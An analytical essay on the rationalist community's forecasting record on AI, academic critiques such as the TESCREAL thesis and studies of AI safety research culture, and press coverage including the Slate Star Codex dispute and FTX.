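A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If someone gives 70% to each of ten events and seven happen, their average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If only five happen, the score worsens to 0.29. The calibration error, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, is zero in the first case and (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 in the second. Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful, because someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every coin toss is perfectly calibrated without being able to predict how any toss will land.

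In the 2023 LessWrong census, Skyler asked people to estimate the weight of NASA's Opportunity rover and the probability that their estimate was within 10% of the right answer. The right answer was 185 kg. On average, people gave themselves a 22% chance, and about 12% succeeded. The calibration error of about 0.01 looks small, but they were right only about half as often as they expected. Some may have remembered the launch mass of 1,063 kg and confidently given that instead. A single question is also a very small sample.

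Another question from that census gives clearer evidence of overconfidence. Skyler asked respondents to pick a number from 1 to 100 and to estimate the chance that a randomly selected respondent had picked the same one. The most popular choice was 37, which 4.4% of people picked, so nobody's true chance was higher than that. The median estimate was a sensible 2%. But 43 of the 415 people who answered said more than 10%, and a few said 99% or more.

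Respondents did better when they judged themselves against one another. Skyler asked those who had given an IQ score how likely their score was to be higher than most other respondents' scores. The median answer was 50% and the mean 47%, which is about right because half the group must be below the median. This is mild evidence against the common suspicion that rationalists overrate themselves, at least when they compare themselves with other rationalists.

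Skyler also tested for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone, as in the case of the jazz-playing accountant. On average, people gave a 58% probability to a global catastrophe and a lower one, 53%, to the catastrophe together with man-made global warming. Many said they had recognised the test, and some individuals still made the mistake.

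If long-standing members do better than newcomers on such questions, they may have learned something, or people who did badly may have lost interest and left. Following the same people over time would separate these explanations, and Skyler keeps an identifying code in the census partly for this reason. The older comparisons have the same weakness. In the 2013 census, CFAR alumni reported finding a useful new technique every 81 days, compared with every 154 days for other LessWrong users, but people who like collecting techniques are more likely to go to a workshop.

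### The record on AI

Selective quotation can easily make a prominent rationalist look prescient or foolish. A fairer test counts a forecast only if its author published it in advance with a date or a probability, and events have since settled it. Yudkowsky's account of the Bank of Japan in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* fails this test because he gives it after the event. He says that by reading economics blogs he recognised that the bank was making mistakes worth trillions of dollars. As proof, he says that the economy had been shrinking and then grew by 2.3% when the bank changed course, but it had also grown in 2010 and 2012, before the change.

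Yudkowsky's early record is poor by this rule. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he expected the Singularity Institute to build an AI that surpassed human beings between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. He has since rejected much of what he believed then. These failed predictions are weak evidence about his judgement now, but they show that he has been confident about an approaching catastrophe before and been wrong.

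Yudkowsky did better in a disagreement with Paul Christiano, an AI-alignment researcher who expected more gradual progress. By early 2022, both had estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Neither man had thought this likely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano had. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of AI progress. By Bayes' theorem, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour his view by about two to one.

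Outside forecasters did no better. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave the same achievement a probability of about 9%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions like those in the intelligence tournament, gave it about 2%. Both groups made their forecasts later than Yudkowsky and Christiano and could have used the extra evidence. Skill at ordinary forecasting evidently didn't carry over to AI progress, where following the technology closely or taking seriously the possibility of sudden gains may have helped more. This makes it harder to credit the rationalists' success on AI to their general training in probability.

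People who expect rapid progress will also overestimate it when it is slower. In the 2023 census, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024. OpenAI released it in August 2025. The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for an uninformed guess of 50%.

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group, erred in the same direction. The group graded its own predictions for 2025 and judged that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the figure to closer to 75% in July 2026. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality, and at 75% it takes about 16. That is a respectable result for a detailed story about a technology whose progress many experts underestimated. But the group graded itself, and a single percentage combines measures on which the scenario did well and badly. The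 early grades also don't test the predictions of the most frightening events, which come later in the story, after AI systems have begun to speed up AI research.

### From fast progress to extinction

A blogger for Econlib (2017) thought the rationality community's views were more likely to be true than those of any other community he knew. He praised its deliberate effort to root out bad habits of thought, but thought it had two blind spots, utilitarian ethics and a "credulous openness" to science-fiction scenarios such as brain emulations and singularities. Rationalists were right to take rapid AI progress seriously when many people laughed at it, but that doesn't mean they are right about all the other scenarios.

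Good forecasts of AI progress only partly support a claim about extinction. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone sees a 30% chance of very rapid progress and a 20% chance that such progress would lead to extinction, with no risk otherwise. The total risk is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If a run of successes by AI systems persuades this person that rapid progress is 60% likely, the total doubles to 12%, but the 20% estimate does not change. A sceptic who shares the forecasts of progress but puts the second figure at 1% would go from 0.3% to 0.6% on the same evidence, and the two would disagree as much as before about whether such machines could be controlled. An AI system's medal in mathematics therefore gives people who felt safe because they expected AI to stay weak more reason to worry than it gives people who expect powerful AI to do as it is told.

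The Olympiad result bears on only part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, which is frightening by most people's standards but far more hopeful than Yudkowsky's view. They differ partly over how suddenly AI will improve, and the result provides a little evidence about that. They also differ over whether researchers can use weaker systems to learn how to control stronger ones, which the Olympiad didn't test.

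## What ethnographers and academic critics found

In April 2024, the online journal First Monday published two studies that critics of AI-risk advocacy now draw on, in a special issue titled *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described how people who fear catastrophe from AI produce and spread their ideas. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres traced the ambition to build general AI to eugenics. Both studies cover far more than LessWrong, so some of their findings apply to rationalists and some only to effective altruists, AI companies or the field as a whole.

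### The "epistemic culture" of AI safety

Sociologists use "epistemic culture" as a neutral term for the habits and institutions through which people in a field, such as physics, produce knowledge and decide what to trust. Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values as well as methods.

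Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where the team worked, lists Ahmed's fellow researchers as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund. They then analysed online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In a companion study, they asked people working on alignment about their daily work. Starting with an effective altruist funder probably made them more likely to find effective altruism at the centre.

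The group's account of community-building opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. Later, while building language models at a technology company, the student reads forum papers in the evenings. At each stage the same people provide company, information and advice about what work matters, so the student comes to give their opinions a lot of weight. The careers advice and campus groups come mostly from effective altruism, and LessWrong comes from the rationalists. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, posted on the effective altruists' own forum, raises a similar concern. It points out that many of the people recruiting newcomers in 2022 and 2023 were not experts in AI and had an incentive not to worry much about whether their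 arguments were solid.

Forecasting spreads ideas by giving people numbers to repeat. A date or a percentage is easier to plan around than "AI might be dangerous some day", and it can go straight into a newspaper article or a grant application. The forecaster's record on other questions gives the number authority, although skill at ordinary forecasting did not carry over to predicting AI's progress in mathematics. Ahmed also said on the podcast that the community had created polling organisations, which supply the media and policymakers with statistics about how many people fear AI. Rationalists and effective altruists both take part in forecasting, and it would be difficult to attribute the practice to one group.

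The finding about research papers applies most directly to rationalists, because Lightcone runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Ahmed said that people post research on web forums without peer review, and that others quickly build on it because they think the problem is urgent. An idea can therefore become established because other writers find it useful, before any outsider has checked it.

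In 2022 the Future Fund announced a prize competition, offering between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of superforecasters found informative. A contest like this gives outsiders a reason to learn the community's terms, and winning one marks somebody as worth listening to. But a funder that offers up to $1.5 million to people who can change its views isn't behaving like a closed group. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the deadline, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the contest, wrote that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. Both the money and the contest came from effective altruism.

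Most successful fields have training, journals, prizes and a set of books that everyone has read. In AI safety, to an unusual degree, the same small network ran and funded all of these, so approval from one part of the network was not very independent of approval from another. That is a good reason to discount the community's agreement, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true. On the podcast, Ahmed went further and said that institutions had fallen for "hype". A study of how people spread a belief can't establish that the belief is wrong, though she may have had other grounds for her claim.

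Later writers have tended to make the group's findings sound broader. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* says this epistemic culture drives much of today's research and policymaking, whereas the original paper says only that members have continued input through their jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes the group's description of AI safety practitioners as people trying to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". That description fits Yudkowsky's institute well but the wider field less well, since many people in it study how current models fail.

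### Religious themes

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, has written more directly about LessWrong. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) she treated the basilisk, with its vengeful future AI, as a case of implicit religion, a term scholars use for religious patterns in the lives of people who don't think of themselves as religious. The term suits LessWrong, where most census respondents are atheists.

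Her title compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even someone who doubts God's existence should live as a believer, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost, however small the chance of receiving it. The basilisk has the same structure, with a vast punishment in place of heaven, and the same weakness. One can imagine a different AI that punishes the people who did help, just as one can imagine a god who disapproves of people who worship him as a bet, and the argument gives no reason to fear one AI more than the other.

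This is a convincing account of the basilisk, but it doesn't extend easily to the community's main warning. Pascal's reasoning is needed when the probability is tiny, and the people who worry most about AI don't think it is tiny. The typical leader surveyed before the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about one in four. These leaders may be badly wrong, but a risk that high would justify worry even if the stakes were finite.

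*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) looks for religious images in a chatbot's output. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, held two long conversations with Claude 3 Opus about consciousness and the end of the world, one of which ran to 43,000 words. He and Singler then traced the chatbot's images to scriptures, new religious movements, science fiction and online communities. Shanahan had opened one conversation with a trick that Mikhail Samin, one of Lightcone's critics, had posted on LessWrong for getting Claude to talk about its own consciousness. The researchers tried to stay neutral about whether any of the ideas were true. The same neutrality is sensible with rationalists, since a prediction that resembles a prophecy may still come true.

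### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym "TESCREAL" from the names of seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and singularitarians were the people on Yudkowsky's early mailing lists. Cosmists hope humanity will spread through space and merge with its machines, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

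Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share so many people, institutions and hopes that they form one bundle. They say this bundle supplies the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost anything a human mind can. In their view, those values descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread among the people building AGI as a result. They argue that the resulting technology harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while its makers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for it. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, because engineers can test those for safety.

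Plenty of evidence shows that the movements overlap. Yudkowsky's singularitarian mailing list grew out of the Extropians' list. Ben Goertzel, who later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, was the Singularity Institute's director of research. Bostrom is a transhumanist, helped found longtermism and was an early contributor to *Overcoming Bias*. The link to eugenics is also real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Ahmed points out that *Superintelligence* includes thought experiments about selecting embryos for particular traits.

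It is much harder to show that a shared history implies shared beliefs. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression partly for eugenic research, but nobody can infer a statistician's views on race from their use of regression. Overlapping membership is also poor evidence that each member holds all the movements' views. LessWrong users are much more likely to call themselves rationalists than effective altruists, even though these are probably the two closest movements of the seven. Globaia, which has published a summary of the thesis, notes that not everyone associated with the movements holds all the views described, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. This qualification is fair, but it makes the thesis much less useful for judging any particular rationalist.

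Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. The doubt is strongest when the people it covers disagree. Goertzel wanted to build general AI, and Yudkowsky came to believe that building it would kill everyone. Karnofsky, an effective altruist, thought the Singularity Institute was probably making things worse. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts, who were asked to give their own views and not defer to others, and found the field more divided than an outsider might suppose.

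Gebru and Torres partly answer this. They argue that utopia and apocalypse go together because a technology powerful enough to create paradise could also destroy humanity, and the fear of destruction gives believers a reason to build it first. That may well describe some founders of AI companies, but it doesn't describe people who want everyone to stop building it. If the same ideology can lead one person to build AGI and another to campaign for a ban, knowing that someone holds it doesn't help predict what they will do.

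The TESCREAL thesis works better as a history of AGI's appeal than as a description of rationalists. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents it mainly as an account of how AGI became a dominant goal. Whether discriminatory attitudes are more common among rationalists than among other computer scientists is a separate question that would require a survey to answer.

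### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Researchers in AI ethics, Gebru's field, study harms such as a hiring program that favours white men or a face-recognition system that leads to a wrongful arrest. They often complain that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how far this disagreement separates the two groups in practice.

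Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that twelve AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search and a language model to pick out the 6,442 that concerned safety or ethics. They classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They mainly measured homophily, which they defined as the share of co-authorship links that join two people on the same side. This measure does not count citations, so a safety researcher who regularly cites ethics papers could still look isolated.

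Homophily, the share of links that stay within a group, was 83.1%, compared with about 50% if links formed at random among two groups of roughly equal size. Contact between the groups also depended on very few people and papers. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the groups, and homophily rose to 90.7% when the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors.

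The 83.1% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because of how it treats people who work on both subjects. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were to other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were to other ethics researchers. For every 100 links across the divide, that implies about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

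(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 0.831

The three percentages fit together exactly if every linked author is classed as either safety or ethics, so the calculation must either leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to a side. There is a clear gap between safety specialists and ethics specialists, but about half of the people who publish regularly in these fields have done some work that touches both.

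The study also has little to do with rationalists in particular. It excludes preprints and forum posts, and therefore most of what people publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Many of the safety papers it includes concern ordinary engineering problems, such as making a classifier robust.

### Whose safety

In a 2023 *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that technical work alone could not deal with the dangers of AI, because those dangers depend on the society that uses it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, quantifies this kind of criticism and combines it with the three studies above. It takes from Ahmed's group the picture of a tightly connected community, from Gebru and Torres the claim that the community's roots lie in eugenics, and from Roytburg and Miller the evidence of separation. It then examines what safety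 papers are about.

A language model sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers per year grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they first outnumbered ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

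Part of this result comes from the definitions, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. They told the model to classify most research on social bias as ethics, so the safety papers were bound to contain little of it. An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk didn't count as mentioning harm to people, although a catastrophe would harm many people. Their best evidence, which doesn't depend on either choice, is that several papers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, work badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers who found this published it as ethics research, so safety specialists who read only their own literature could easily miss it.

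Silva and Oduro go further and attribute the omission to the field's eugenic roots, which a count of papers can't establish. The four machine-learning conferences in their sample had only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 on safety or ethics, so the habits of those conferences may explain the omission as much as anything Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote. People without those roots also worry about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent his career in mainstream machine learning, told *Rolling Stone* that AI overtaking human intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

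They also found that 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, covered control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects closest to the public warnings about catastrophe. A large amount of safety research now goes through peer review, but the claims that advocates most want the public to believe mostly do not, at least at these conferences.

### The price of working outside universities

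The field's insularity was hardly the advocates' fault at first. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compares the suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Government agencies had little interest in funding the work. If Yudkowsky had needed the approval of a department, a journal and a grant committee, he would probably have studied something else, and research on how to control a machine cleverer than its makers might have started ten years later.

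Independent organisations also work faster. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research non-profit Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science isn't very good in any case. So many overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT that one of the main conferences has condemned the practice in writing.

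Speed and freedom came with dependence on a small circle of people and donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article. Researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, homes and relationships. Academics marry one another too, but a physicist's experiment is usually reviewed by someone who doesn't know its author socially. Even researchers with jobs in alignment must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, typically by posting good work on LessWrong.

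This can lead to wasted effort as well as bias. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers studying the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering existing methods. More seriously, researchers have compared studies of AI "scheming" with the attempts to teach apes language fifty years ago, when experimenters badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the apes did. They warn that people who already expect AI systems to turn against their makers could make the same mistake.

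*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight rules for AI safety research, including independent checks on important claims. The rules draw on how engineers show that aircraft and nuclear plants are safe. Navaie argues that safety research needs stricter rules because an ordinary AI researcher only has to show that a system can do something, while a safety researcher has to show that it won't do something, even under pressure. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

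The pilot covered only ten papers, and Navaie coded them alone. It didn't compare them with ordinary AI research, which may do no better. A new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to carry out, though outsiders can audit a paper before publication. The larger study Navaie has registered should give a firmer answer.

The old excuse for insularity is much weaker now that outsiders are willing to review the work. Applications to MATS, the training programme that rented Lighthaven, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer quotes Saphra calling safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Speed is still a good reason to publish a result at once, but not to avoid having it checked afterwards. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not using the usual channels. Some said they were too busy, others that they didn't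 know how to write a machine-learning paper, and others that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

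## How journalists and authors have portrayed the community

Newspaper and magazine profiles have probably reached far more people than the academic criticism has. Most of the best-known profiles describe who the rationalists are and how they live, with much less on whether they are right about AI. A few prominent pieces can show how some journalists framed the group, but not what readers believed afterwards. They may also not be typical of the coverage, since several became famous because people argued about them.

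### Profiles from 2012 to 2019

Nitasha Tiku's "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", about futurists in New York, appeared on the cover of the *New York Observer* in July 2012. Tiku thought LessWrong's ideas about the future belonged in a 3D cinema more than in a graduate seminar, but she also wrote that members had made themselves "a lot harder to dismiss" as a doomsday cult by calling themselves rationalists. Members who disliked the name expected outsiders to find it boastful. Tiku seems to have thought it deserved some attention, although she still raised the comparison with a cult.

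Members disagreed about whether the profile was kind. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Article about LW*, one reader called it "exceptionally nice for a hit piece", and another thought it made members sound as if they were having fun while doing something useful. A member who knew the groups in Toronto and Waterloo was disappointed and didn't recognise them in the profile.

Sam Frank spent much longer with the community for *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015). He interviewed Yudkowsky at MIRI, attended a CFAR workshop, and had several long conversations with Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute. Frank used "rationalist" for people who had learned to argue on Yudkowsky's website, for a philosophy, and for the staff of Vassar's company MetaMed, which sold reviews of the medical literature starting at $25,000. Vassar told him that the medicine mattered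 less than showing the world that reason works.

Frank explained the AI argument briefly and accurately, using the example of a machine that makes paperclips. He wrote that AI researchers did not agree that an intelligence explosion was possible, or that a team of rationalists was the best defence against one. This is a serious objection, but he didn't develop it. One of his roommates at the workshop was a Google scientist who worked on neural networks. In the remark Frank quoted, the scientist called the other guests the nicest people you could meet but asked whether effective, rational people would be there.

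The article has far more about the people, including details such as Vassar's twitching eyelid and a German student's socks and sandals. Its subtitle calls them "apocalyptic libertarians", and Frank, a democratic socialist who had been arrested during the Occupy Wall Street protests, judged them largely by their politics. He later told LessWrong users that he didn't consider them typical of Silicon Valley, and that things that first seemed weird to him had taken months to seem more normal. Readers of the magazine would have had about an hour to make the same adjustment.

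John Horgan first interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and admitted that it went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil. He interviewed him again for Scientific American in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, this time calling him "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence". Horgan enjoyed Yudkowsky's arrogance, which he attributed to a lack of formal education, but he also introduced Yudkowsky's beliefs alongside a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus.

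The first book about the community was *The AI Does Not Hate You: Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World* (2019) by Tom Chivers, a British science journalist. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a triumph and said that Chivers had talked in person to many of the community's leading figures, though Yudkowsky would answer only technical questions, by Skype. Aaronson is a friend of the community, so his praise mainly shows that people close to it thought Chivers had been fair.

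### The Slate Star Codex dispute

In early 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, was preparing an article about Scott Alexander's blog, *Slate Star Codex*. Alexander understood that the paper was interested in how early he had warned about the coronavirus and recommended masks. He wrote under his real first and middle names and had tried to keep his surname private. In June Metz told him he had found out the surname and would print it.

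In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander gave two reasons for objecting. As a psychiatrist, he thought patients who could read his daily opinions would have too personal a relationship with him, which would interfere with their care. He also feared for his safety, because people had stalked or attacked other bloggers after learning who they were. When the *Times* wouldn't change its decision, he deleted the blog and posted an explanation. By his count, 513,000 people read it, and hundreds or perhaps thousands cancelled their subscriptions to the paper.

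At his request, supporters organised a petition, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com* (to dox someone is to publish their identity against their will). It asked the editors only to leave out his real name. The investor Paul Graham and the psychologist Steven Pinker were among the first to sign.

According to Aaronson in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, the *New York Times* planned to print Alexander's surname because its policy required it, even in an article that was going to be positive. The policy has some merit, since readers have an interest in knowing who an influential writer is. In the post that replaced his blog, quoted by Sokka shot first (2021) in *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex*, Alexander admitted that he hadn't hidden his identity very well, but said it was still better hidden than it would be if the *Times* printed his name.

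Robby Soave replied in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* that the *Times* had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar cases. He also acknowledged that any reader of the blog could already find the name through Google. But Alexander was worried about the reverse, that patients who knew his surname might find the blog. His objection seems reasonable, especially as the surname would have added very little to an article about his writing.

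The *New Yorker* published first, on 9 July 2020, with an article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus on how a "controversial rationalist blogger" had become a martyr in Silicon Valley's war with the media. Lewis-Kraus wrote much more about that war and the rationalists' way of arguing than about AI. The economist David Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, found the article perceptive and "reasonably fair", noting that it mostly criticised the overreaction of people in Silicon Valley and left out the blogger's surname. De Marco (2020), in *Scooped*, reported that the blog's fans on Reddit mostly liked the article and that readers of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, were more divided.

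Alexander then left his job so that his troubles wouldn't affect his employer and colleagues, and in January 2021 he began blogging again under his full name, Scott Siskind. The *Times* ran Metz's article on 13 February with the headline "Silicon Valley's Safe Space". His name was already public by then, and people argued about whether the article was true.

Alexander's strongest complaint concerns Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book notorious for its claims about race and IQ. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and in the same sentence identified Murray as having proposed a link between race and IQ. The post was about poverty. Alexander doubted that a 55-year-old lorry driver in Kentucky could learn to program, and agreed with Murray that the government should guarantee such people an income. A reader of the *Times* would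 reasonably have concluded that the two men agreed about race, which the post doesn't support.

Metz also wrote that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander replied that he had meant a particular group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. He added that at least three years earlier he had crossed out the line and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. The article was accurate on this point, if ungenerous, because Alexander had made the comparison and Metz wrote "some feminists". Alexander also responded to the suggestion that he was connected to right-wing figures such as Peter Thiel, saying that he and Thiel had once exchanged about two sentences at a party.

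Alexander believed that the *Times* had misrepresented him as punishment for embarrassing it, and that Metz had probably written the piece under pressure. The only evidence he gave was that people "in the know" had warned him to expect this. Matthew Yglesias, on his site Slow Boring, called the article terrible but found Alexander's view of it too conspiratorial. A more ordinary explanation is that the deletion and the outcry had given Metz a bigger story, about a blogger with powerful friends in technology, which was bound to be less flattering than one about masks.

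Other writers defended the *Times* or were less bothered by its article. Tanner Greer, whom the petition's organisers had thanked, wrote in *The Framers and the Framed*, on The Scholar's Stage, that Elizabeth Spiers's *My New Band Is* made the most compelling case for the paper. Spiers, once an editor at Gawker, had known the investor Balaji Srinivasan, one of the paper's angriest critics, for about 20 years. She thought some of the questions about speech were legitimate but found other complaints ridiculous. Will Wilkinson, who had long moved in and around the community, learned little from the article but didn't find it especially objectionable. Eric Newcomer, a technology reporter, agreed in *Weekend reading* with much of what Yglesias and other critics said about Silicon Valley, but thought it conflicted with Metz's article less than they supposed.

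Metz has since been willing to discuss the article with his critics. In March 2024 he gave an on-the-record interview to a LessWrong writer, published as ZMD (2024), *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*.

### The charge about race and neoreaction

The argument over Murray reflected a broader charge that rationalists had sheltered racism and neoreaction by being willing to debate anything. Neoreaction is a small internet movement that rejects democracy in favour of rule by a monarch or something like a chief executive. Its best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Lewis-Kraus had also made the charge, writing that rationalists gave "safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas", among them scientific racism, which presents belief in inferior races as a scientific finding.

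Some neoreactionaries joined the discussions on LessWrong in its early years, and one participant later founded an ethno-nationalist blog called *More Right*. Left-wing critics wrote about the connection well before the *Times* did. *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel*, a 2017 essay in Viewpoint Magazine, tied speculation about superhuman AI, including Roko's basilisk, to neoreactionary politics. In 2019 Ana Teixeira Pinto, writing in the art journal *Third Text*, connected both the basilisk and *More Right* to a new form of fascism.

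Very few members have said they hold such views. In the 2013 LessWrong census, 40 of 1,636 respondents (2.4%) called themselves reactionaries, a category that *Harper's* described as including everyone from scientific racists to monarchists. In 2016, 28 of 3,060 (0.9%) called themselves neoreactionary. People with unpopular opinions may avoid surveys or give safer answers, but it's hard to believe that the true number was many times higher. Yudkowsky has firmly rejected neoreaction, and Alexander wrote 30,000 words condemning one of the right-wing figures named in the *Times*.

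These figures don't fully answer the charge, because a community can spread ideas that few of its members accept. In *Rat Traps*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Sheon Han reported that critics saw the blogs as a "trapdoor" into movements like neoreaction. Han thought some members gave thinkers such as Nick Land, a philosopher associated with neoreaction, more serious attention than they deserved, but also that a community anyone can join will always risk being judged by its worst members. To test the trapdoor claim, someone would have to follow new readers for several years and compare them with similar people who read something else, and nobody seems to have done this.

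Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, summed up Metz's thesis as saying that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He accepted this in the sense that some people who are taught to think for themselves will think bad things, and he judged the risk worth taking. But the same is true of people who use a university or a public library, so Metz's charge is interesting only if the risk was unusually high among rationalists.

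Noah Smith gave a different reply in Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*. If Alexander's blog had been quietly promoting right-wing ideas to technology leaders for most of a decade, he argued, it hadn't worked, since they had supported Black Lives Matter and banned Donald Trump from their platforms. That was a good argument in February 2021, but it is harder to make now that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos have sat near Trump at his second inauguration. Their attendance doesn't show that a blog changed their minds, however, and most of Alexander's readers dislike Trump.

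Rationalists usually defend open debate by saying that a bad idea does more harm when it is forbidden than when people can refute it. They haven't always followed this rule. When Roko posted his basilisk in 2010, Yudkowsky deleted it as a danger to readers and banned the subject for five years. Critics can fairly ask why a story about a vengeful computer needed suppressing when racism didn't. But the ban made the basilisk famous, as defenders of open debate would have predicted.

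Alexander's own views on race and intelligence are still in dispute. In his reply to the *Times* he called Murray's views on race offensive and denied the implication that he agreed with them, but he didn't set out his own position. A commenter on *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)*, an instalment of a critical series posted on the EA Forum, asked why he had later reviewed a book by the political writer Richard Hanania without mentioning what the commenter called Hanania's racism, even though the review ended by discussing Hanania's motives. The commenter also asked why Alexander, if he had changed his mind, didn't say so loudly. His silence is weak evidence either way, since a writer whose words have already appeared out of context in a national newspaper has good reason to avoid the subject.

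### FTX and guilt by association

The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and its most famous example of earning money to give it away. The movement lost his funding and much of its reputation. Critics asked whether a philosophy of doing the most good had made it easier for him to justify stealing, and whether the movement's leaders had scrutinised such a useful donor closely enough.

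Rationalists were an obvious next subject for reporters covering effective altruism, because the two movements share people, donors and a worry about AI. In March 2023 Ellen Huet of Bloomberg reported on effective altruism's problems beyond Bankman-Fried, and much of what she found, including accounts of abuse, concerned rationalists in the Bay Area. She noted that some rationalists don't consider themselves effective altruists, and vice versa. But her examples of how the rationalist movement "valorizes extremes" were seeking truth above all else, donating the most money and doing the utmost good, and the last two describe effective altruism better.

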